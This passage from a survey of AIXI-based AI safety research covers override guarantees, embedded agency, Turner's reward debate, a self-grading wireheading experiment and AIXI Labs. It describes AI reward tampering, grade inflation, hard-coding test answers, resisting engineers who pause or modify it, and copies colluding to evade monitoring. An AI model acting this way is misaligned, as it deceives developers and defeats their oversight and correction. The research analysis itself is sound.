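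Each additional bit doubles both numbers. At ten steps per second, 7 billion steps take about 22 years.

These figures are upper bounds. The safety proof requires the agent to hand over much less often, because the stopping probabilities at those moments add up to at most 1. With $L$ at one million, there can be at most half a million such moments. The agent may also hand over for other reasons, and there is no theorem on how often it would do so in practice. A prior that gave the true environment a weight of one half would lower the bound from 7 billion steps to 70 million.

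The number of bits needed for a useful guarantee is less encouraging. Twenty bits are two or three characters of ordinary program text, and they have to cover both the description of the event and the constant $C$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that $C$ exists but not how large it is, and it depends on the choice of universal machine. Designers therefore can't check whether a particular $L$ protects them from a particular event. The description of the event may be shorter than expected, though, because the program that recognises $E$ can read the whole history. It doesn't have to describe cameras or people if it can learn about them from what the agent has already seen.

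### Useful novelty and fallible mentors

The theorem applies to breakthroughs as well as disasters. If no mentor has ever cured a certain disease and a short program could recognise the cure, the optimising policy won't be the first to produce it. If the mentors have short programs and $L$ is large enough, the agent never takes an action that none of them might take. It can still outperform them by choosing better among their actions, as in the coin example. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, provided somebody can verify that they are safe.

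A mentor's mistake can remove the protection, since $E$ is no longer new once a mentor has triggered it. This need not happen at once. The optimising policy can bring about the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if

$$n \log_2^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C} .$$

If $L$ is a thousand times larger than necessary, the optimising policy can't be responsible for any of the first 36 occurrences. The designers can therefore gain some tolerance for mistakes if they accept a bound on overrides that is a thousand times larger.

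It is harder to make sure that the mentors never go first. Each mentor inherits situations that the optimising policy and the other mentors created. Similarly, a careful driver may be safe in a car they have driven from the start but crash one handed over at high speed. Ebtekar and Cohen say that we need to study how feasible it is for mentors to stay safe under these conditions. The 2020 coin example shows how the agent's own choices can make a mentor's last step much more likely.

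The agent might also build a successor without an override. Much like the safely interruptible agent, the optimising policy plans as though it will never have to yield, so it has no reason to preserve the override in a machine it builds. A mentor who takes over the original agent may then be unable to stop the successor. Building a successor is an event, so under the theorem the optimising policy will not be the first to do it if a short enough program can recognise it. However, a program that distinguishes a dangerous successor from ordinary software might be too long.

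### Replacing the ideal predictor

Nobody can run Golden Handcuffs as defined, because no program can compute the agent's expected value exactly or decide in every case whether the override applies. Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They hope that neural networks, with their bias towards simple explanations, could stand in for the ideal predictor.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies what such a substitution does to the guarantees. The analysis assumes a fixed number of steps and a network whose predictions are close to the ideal ones on average over its training situations. This average can hide large errors in rare environments and after actions that were rare in training. If the network's total excess error is $\eta$ bits and the agent visits some situations up to $\kappa$ times as often as they occurred in training, the error in an environment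 with a $K$-bit description can be of order

$$\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K} .$$

Suwandi proves this is unavoidable for infinitely many environments. Planning with the network makes the problem worse, because the agent seeks out situations where the network is too optimistic.

Golden Handcuffs is especially sensitive to such errors because its safety depends on tiny probabilities. Suppose the ideal predictor assigns a probability of 2 in a million to a reward of $-L$ for ever, and the expected reward is otherwise 1. With $L$ at one million, the value is $-1$ and a mentor takes over. If a network assigns that outcome a tenth of the probability, the value is 0.8 and the optimising policy stays in control. The two predictions differ by only about four millionths of a bit, so training could easily fail to correct the error.

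Designers can allow for error by handing over earlier. If they know that the network's value estimate is never more than 0.2 too high, a threshold of $-0.8$ catches every case in which the ideal agent would hand over. Suwandi derives a margin of this kind. But in the example above the estimate was 1.8 too high, and a threshold of 0.8 would make the agent hand over most of the time. The size of the error is also hard to know after unusual histories, which are the ones the override exists for. After a history that occurs once in a thousand training runs, the error can be a thousand times larger than the average, and Suwandi proves that no analysis can remove this factor.

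Suwandi gives a counterexample in which an approximate agent hands over to the mentor exactly when the ideal agent does, but doesn't avoid the same events. The ideal agent's safety also depends on which action the optimising policy takes between handovers, and an agent with slightly different values may choose one that triggers $E$.

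## How far the results apply to real systems

Even a network that imitated the ideal predictor perfectly would differ from the formal agents in two ways. It would run on a computer that is part of the world, so physical events could damage it and people could alter it. Its goals would come from training, whereas AIXI maximises reward by definition.

### The anvil problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and acts only through the controller, and nothing in the game can reach him. A real agent is more like Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts, and has no clear boundary where her inputs and outputs begin.

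*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) describes how a robot that reasoned like Alexei but lived like Emmy might drop an anvil on its own computer, because it wouldn't understand that it would be destroying itself.

AIXI can represent part of what would happen after the anvil falls. Some of its candidate environments give a reward of 0 forever from then on, and others stop producing output. Bensinger objects that a program that stops describes the end of everything, rather than a world that continues without AIXI. But Martin and colleagues proved that, for a reward maximiser, an environment that stops producing output is equivalent to one that gives a reward of 0 forever.

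AIXI has no way to represent damage to its own reasoning. Like the ignorant chess agent, it expects to keep choosing well whatever happens to its computer. A candidate environment can predict that the anvil will break the camera or the arm, but not that a damaged computer will make bad choices. A speaker in the dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI* points out that AIXI will also remain confident that damage to its body can't corrupt its memories.

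AIXI cannot learn from a punishment that comes after the anvil has destroyed it. Hutter suggests that a person could watch AIXI and lower its reward as soon as it starts to lift the anvil. This might stop AIXI from dropping anvils on itself, but it would not learn why they are dangerous, so it might still pour acid on its circuits.

In the online discussion of Bensinger's essay, a parent replied that children would kill themselves by similar mistakes if nobody watched them. Bensinger agreed and said the key question is whether AIXI ever grows up. Another commenter imagined AIXI running on several machines that are in different places and share their data. Losing one would stop AIXI from seeing or acting in that place, so it might learn from such losses what losing all its machines would mean.

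Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the missing-probability work, has proposed a fix. Suppose engineers interfere with the robot's circuits so that its arm moves right when AIXI's formula selects left. If AIXI treats the recorded action "right" as its own choice, it learns only what happens when the arm moves right. Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step. It gets "left", sees from the camera images that the arm went right, and can learn that interfering with the circuits changes what it does.

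Let $f$ be the rule by which the interference changes actions, and let $\mu_f$ be an environment that first applies $f$ to each action and then responds as $\mu$ would. Wyeth proves that

$$V_{\mu}(\text{repaired AIXI, actions changed by } f) \;=\; V_{\mu_f}(\text{AIXI, actions unchanged}) .$$

The repaired agent therefore does as well as AIXI would in a world whose rules included the interference. If $f$ is computable, this is one of the worlds AIXI considers possible, so the agent can learn to plan around the damage.

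Wyeth argues informally that such an agent would avoid the anvil. After some harmless interference, it would expect a crushed computer to mean permanent interference. No one has proved this for any agent that could run on a real computer. A real approximation of AIXI would also make its own mistakes, which it might take for interference. Wyeth could not establish whether the agent would then seek more computing power to reduce these mistakes.

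The repair also gives the agent a new motive to stop engineers from pausing or modifying it, if it understands what it would lose when they interfere with its actions.

### A world that contains the modeller

AIXI's candidate environments are all computable, but AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2017) prove in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit-computable, contrary to Hutter's earlier description, although some limit-computable agents come arbitrarily close to its value.

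A real machine can't store an accurate model of a world larger than itself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this undermines many theoretical guarantees, which require the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses.

An agent that does include itself in its model can run into a different difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and can take either \$5 or \$10. Before choosing, it searches for proofs about the result of each choice. Suppose it proves "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0". It then takes the \$5. This choice makes the statement true, because the agent doesn't take the \$10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.

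The agent can work all of this out, so it can prove that the statement would be true if it were provable. By Löb's theorem, any statement with this property is provable, so the agent finds the proof, given enough time, and takes the \$5. AIXI avoids this problem because it treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, not as facts to predict.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way of putting AIXI into its own model. Their *joint AIXI* uses a universal prior over whole histories, so it predicts its actions by the same rules as its observations and rewards. When it considers an action $a_t$, it updates its weights as though it had already observed itself taking that action:

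$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}\,a_t) = \frac{w_\nu\, \nu(h_{<t}\,a_t)}{\sum_{\nu'} w_{\nu'}\, \nu'(h_{<t}\,a_t)} .$$

In an invented example, two models are equally probable. In model A, the agent presses the left button 90 per cent of the time and always gets a reward of 1. In model B, it presses the left button 10 per cent of the time and always gets 0. The buttons have no effect in either model, so ordinary AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either button. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 if it presses left and 0.1 if it presses right, because pressing left is evidence for model A. Choosing the action that gives the best evidence of a good outcome is called *evidential decision theory*.

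Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives that number as its reward. AIXI's mixture gives this environment a fixed positive weight, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of rewards never falls below that weight. For joint AIXI, this probability falls to zero on some sequence of actions. Joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match its action.

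Missing probability contributes to this failure. Suppose joint AIXI assigns a probability of 0.7 to the correct reward and 0 to the wrong one, and leaves 0.3 unassigned. Rescaling these numbers to add to one gives the correct reward a probability of 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this rescaling, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment of the class, whatever actions it takes. They think the result is unlikely to hold in environments that involve chance, but leave the question open.

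The theorem about failure assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and no program can compute the harmful sequence. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that it would behave badly in practice.

They think more highly of a version of AIXI that uses a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. It may answer at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. The oracle lets AIXI model itself. One such oracle is limit-computable, so in principle a program could approximate the agent. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

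Meulemans and colleagues build on this construction. Their agent's hypotheses are complete universes that include its own policy, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The true universe is among these hypotheses, so the usual convergence result applies even while other agents are learning about the agent.

This changes how the agent treats its copies. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets a reward of 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If the agent treats its choice as independent of the other's, defecting is always better. But if it believes that the other will make the same choice with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.6q$ for cooperating and $0.2q + (1-q)$ for defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above about 71 per cent.

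Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of the universe, because universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions. This may help AI systems negotiate with each other, but could be a problem for designers who use one copy of a system to monitor another. If both copies would gain from ignoring each other's misconduct, they might do so without communicating.

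### Which safety results need the separation

Some of the earlier results hardly depend on the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment, but others fail if something can alter the computer the agent runs on.

| Result | What it assumes | If the agent is part of the world |
|---|---|---|
| A reward maximiser tampers when tampering has higher value | Actions can change the reward process | Still applies, because the reward process was already part of the environment |
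| After tampering, it defends its computer | It understands that its choices depend on the computer | AIXI may not understand this, but an agent that does has a stronger motive |
| A learner is safely interruptible | No action can change the interruption mechanism | Fails if the agent can rewrite the mechanism |
| BoMAI eventually stops planning for the outside world | Nobody tampers with its computer, and the true world is among its hypotheses | Depends on the sealed room and on a model that can include the computer |
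| Mentee eventually does as well as its mentor | The true world is among its hypotheses | Needs a larger class of hypotheses, such as one based on a reflective oracle |
| The Golden Handcuffs optimiser never goes first | The computer carries out the calculation and the override exactly | Survives a false model of the world, but not damage to the override |

The arguments that predict tampering apply to real systems better than the guarantees of good behaviour do. An embedded agent can tamper in more ways than AIXI can, because it can change its own computer as well as its reward. To use the guarantees, designers would have to protect the computer in some way that the proofs do not provide.

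### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorem with coauthors, rejects a different step. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training with reward doesn't normally produce an agent whose main goal is reward. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward.

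His argument concerns policy gradient methods. A simple version changes a network's weights $\theta$ after an action $a$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid h) .$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards, and $\alpha$ scales the change. If the reward is above average, the update makes the action more probable after similar histories. The reward affects how the network changes, but the network doesn't have to receive it as an input or represent it. In AIXI's formula, by contrast, the agent maximises the sum of rewards.

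Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever led to this behaviour, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot may learn how the button works. It has no obvious reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened thoughts about doing so. It also has a reason not to, since pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of putting rubbish away. The realistic chess agent refused a constant utility function for the same reason.

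Turner argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for everything that always goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that aim to pass on as many genes as possible.

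Turner's argument is close to Cohen's argument about the box model and the camera model. Both start from the fact that an agent can't use ordinary experience to distinguish reward from the things that accompany it. Cohen's agent is uncertain what its goal refers to, so it has a reason to run a test. Turner's robot already has a goal and doesn't treat reward as evidence about what that goal should be. The dispute is therefore largely about whether training produces an agent that is still trying to find out what its goal should be.

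Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms arrive at a policy with maximal reward. Turner objects that these theorems require the agent to explore in ways that no sensible agent would. If the highest reward came from taking a drug on the other side of the world, such an algorithm would eventually have the agent travel there and take it. A real agent can foresee the effect of the drug and stay at home. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill people and take control of its reward, but he doesn't know of any real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit.

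His conclusion is less reassuring than his title suggests. He expects that trained agents may value reward to some degree, and he doesn't rule out that some could value it strongly. His colleague Quintin Pope says in the essay that an AI would probably want to control the button anyway, to prevent updates that would change its values. Such an agent tampers with the reward process to protect another goal, which may be no better for the people who want to use the button than if it tampered to get reward.

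Turner has since become less confident in his 2022 assumption that an agent would acquire other goals before it had any idea of reward. Language models learn about reward from their training text, which includes many descriptions of AI systems that seek it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. He still predicts that ordinary training by itself won't turn a system into a reward optimizer.

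### Does good performance require pursuing reward?

Michael Cohen replied to Turner's argument with his example of the unfamiliar video games, in which an agent does well only if it finds out what the score depends on. He concludes that an agent can't be extremely good at getting reward in general unless it tries to get reward. He therefore thinks the first of his six assumptions, about forming hypotheses, still holds despite Turner's objection.

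Critics answered that an agent can understand what produces reward without wanting it. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because he doesn't want to become someone who lives for the drug. Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motive doesn't matter if it is pursuing reward. For example, if Edward Snowden tried to walk into the White House, we could predict his arrest without knowing why he went.

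Cohen's reply works as long as the agent keeps pursuing reward, but when it would stop depends on why it pursues reward. Suppose one agent uses the score to learn how to win a game, and another wants the score itself. They play the same way until they discover how to overwrite the score. The agent that wants to win then has no reason to overwrite it, unless it decides that winning might mean having a high score. The game shows that a capable agent needs to understand reward, but not which of these two agents training would produce.

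The example also assumes that the agent sees its reward while it plays. A language model may never see its training rewards, which may affect it only through updates to its weights. Wyeth accepted in March 2026 that present systems don't receive rewards in use the way AIXI does. But developers want systems to work on longer tasks and keep learning as they go. The updates may then come many times during one task, and a capable system could infer from them how well it is doing. Developers might also put the rewards directly into the system's input to make it easier to steer. Wyeth thinks such a system would be much more like AIXI.

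He considers three ways in which it might still end up pursuing something else.

- Its circumstances may change so much after training that whatever it was pursuing no longer makes sense.
- It may think about its own nature and stop caring about reward.
- It may have pursued a close substitute for reward all along, and the two may come apart when, say, the year changes.

Discussions with Cohen made Wyeth less worried about the second and third possibilities. Training pushes a system towards reward across many tasks and several large changes in circumstances, so he expects the goal to generalise too. He doubts that a new date could ruin the system's goal without also ruining its abilities.

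Further training can correct a lost ability because the system starts to fail at its tasks, but a system that pursues a good substitute for reward doesn't fail, so training has nothing to correct. A system's abilities can therefore generalise well while its goal remains undetermined. Longer tasks and continual learning would help only if they often produced cases where reward and its substitutes differ. Developers try to avoid those cases because they are the ones where their reward is wrong.

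A critic of Wyeth's research programme argues that developers would have little reason to move towards systems that treat reward as AIXI does, because such systems would be poor products. In practice, people use reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want. Developers now train a model on human text first and then reward it in short episodes, through a channel that is fairly hard to tamper with. They keep this method partly because the resulting systems tend to understand the signal as intended. The critic concludes that AIXI solves a different problem from the one that useful AI systems have to solve.

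This is a good reason to doubt that progress leads straight to AIXI, but developers can reject only the failures they notice. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent left its camera alone as long as people were likely to repair it. Developers would mistake such an agent for one that had understood the signal. The critic also concedes that episodes may not stay short, and asks for a sequence of agents that get steadily better at learning what people want until one suddenly behaves like AIXI. Nobody in the exchange produced such a sequence, but one would be a useful test of Wyeth's view.

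### What experiments on language models can separate

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's grade for its own work becomes its reward. They used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used a policy gradient method of the kind Turner discusses.

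The experiment compared three conditions. In the control condition, the model gave an answer and received the answer's true score as reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the reward was the grade the model gave its own answer.

If honest work earns a reward of at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ per round, an ideal planner would always give itself the top grade. Doing so earns a reward of 1 in every round, which is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more than honest work earns. This prediction assumes that the planner can inflate its grades forever and that nobody reacts.

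When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The true score measures overlap with a reference summary, so even good summaries score well below 1. Africa and Ting also measured inflation, the average grade minus the average true score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it had no effect, so the models were already overconfident, and using the grade as the reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative otherwise.

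Llama mostly stopped doing its tasks when it controlled its reward. Mistral still answered about 75 per cent of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its reward and keep doing some of its work.

The experiment is good evidence that control over the reward causes grade inflation, because the honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade counted. It doesn't show whether the model was pursuing reward or had only acquired a habit that reward produced. The policy gradient makes high grades more probable whenever they bring more reward, even if the model has not learned that the grade is its reward. A habit is especially plausible here because the identical prompts gave the model no information about which condition it was in. To find out whether the model was pursuing reward, the experimenters would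 have had to change what produced the reward after training and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect the reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy them.

Turner draws a similar distinction for language models that write code. They sometimes hard-code the expected answers to a test instead of solving the problem. This is reward hacking, but it isn't evidence that the model is a reward optimizer, because it may do this from habit or because it wants the tests to pass. He also points to an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards modifying its own reward function. Claude modified it in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This counts against a strong and general desire for reward in that model, though a model might also leave its reward function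 alone from habit or because it didn't consider changing it.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also mean only that it wants to do well, or it may be repeating how its training text describes AI systems.

Turner has proposed a stricter test. He would accept that ordinary training had produced a reward optimizer if, in many different situations, a system gave up the task to get reward more than 70 per cent of the time when it could have only one of them, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The system must not have been told to maximise reward or trained on examples of doing so. A further test would repeat the experiment with a model trained on no text about AI, to check that the system wasn't imitating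 such text. These tests would distinguish seeking reward from wanting to do the task much better than a count of hacked tasks. They could still miss a system that plans far ahead, because it may choose the task whenever it expects people to punish the other choice.

### AIXI Labs

In July 2026, Wyeth and his colleagues announced AIXI Labs, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI through variants of AIXI. Its founders believe that agents which keep learning over long periods become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. They say this claim still needs a more rigorous basis, and they are unsure how closely real agents will approach AIXI or by what route.

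The organisation plans to look for theorems that predict how systems could escape human control and test the predictions by training models that misbehave in the predicted way. It also wants to build practical versions of the cautious agents that Cohen and others have designed, such as the Golden Handcuffs agent. The founders think this project can succeed only if alignment turns out to be fairly easy and there is somewhat more time before superintelligence arrives. They also want to use the prototypes to find out how their own safety measures fail.

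The idea of adapting an ideal agent's design for a practical one is older than AIXI Labs. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* had already expressed the hope that developers could build BoMAI's safety features into practical systems, once someone had analysed whether those features would still work. AIXI Labs has to supply that analysis. The July announcement described plans but no results.

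One obstacle is that designs like Golden Handcuffs need access to a system's predictions. A language model trained only to predict text provides probabilities, but as Meulemans and colleagues observe, developers usually go on to train it with reinforcement learning, which turns it into a policy. Wyeth accepts that the policy's planning is no longer visible, so designers may be able to inspect less of a system's reasoning than theory based on AIXI suggests. Developers could keep a separate predictive model and plan with it, but they would then have to show that the resulting system was accurate enough for the safety proofs and useful enough to compete.

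Some readers of the announcement worried that making AI systems more like AIXI would be dangerous. The founders replied that they don't intend to train language models to resemble AIXI and would, if anything, advise against it. Wyeth holds that AIXI may be the simplest model that contains the main problems of aligning a superintelligence. This view requires that AIXI can represent the dangers of trained systems, even if those systems don't converge on AIXI. A system that doesn't want reward but seizes the button to protect its values would fit the models of agents with other utility functions better than it fits AIXI.
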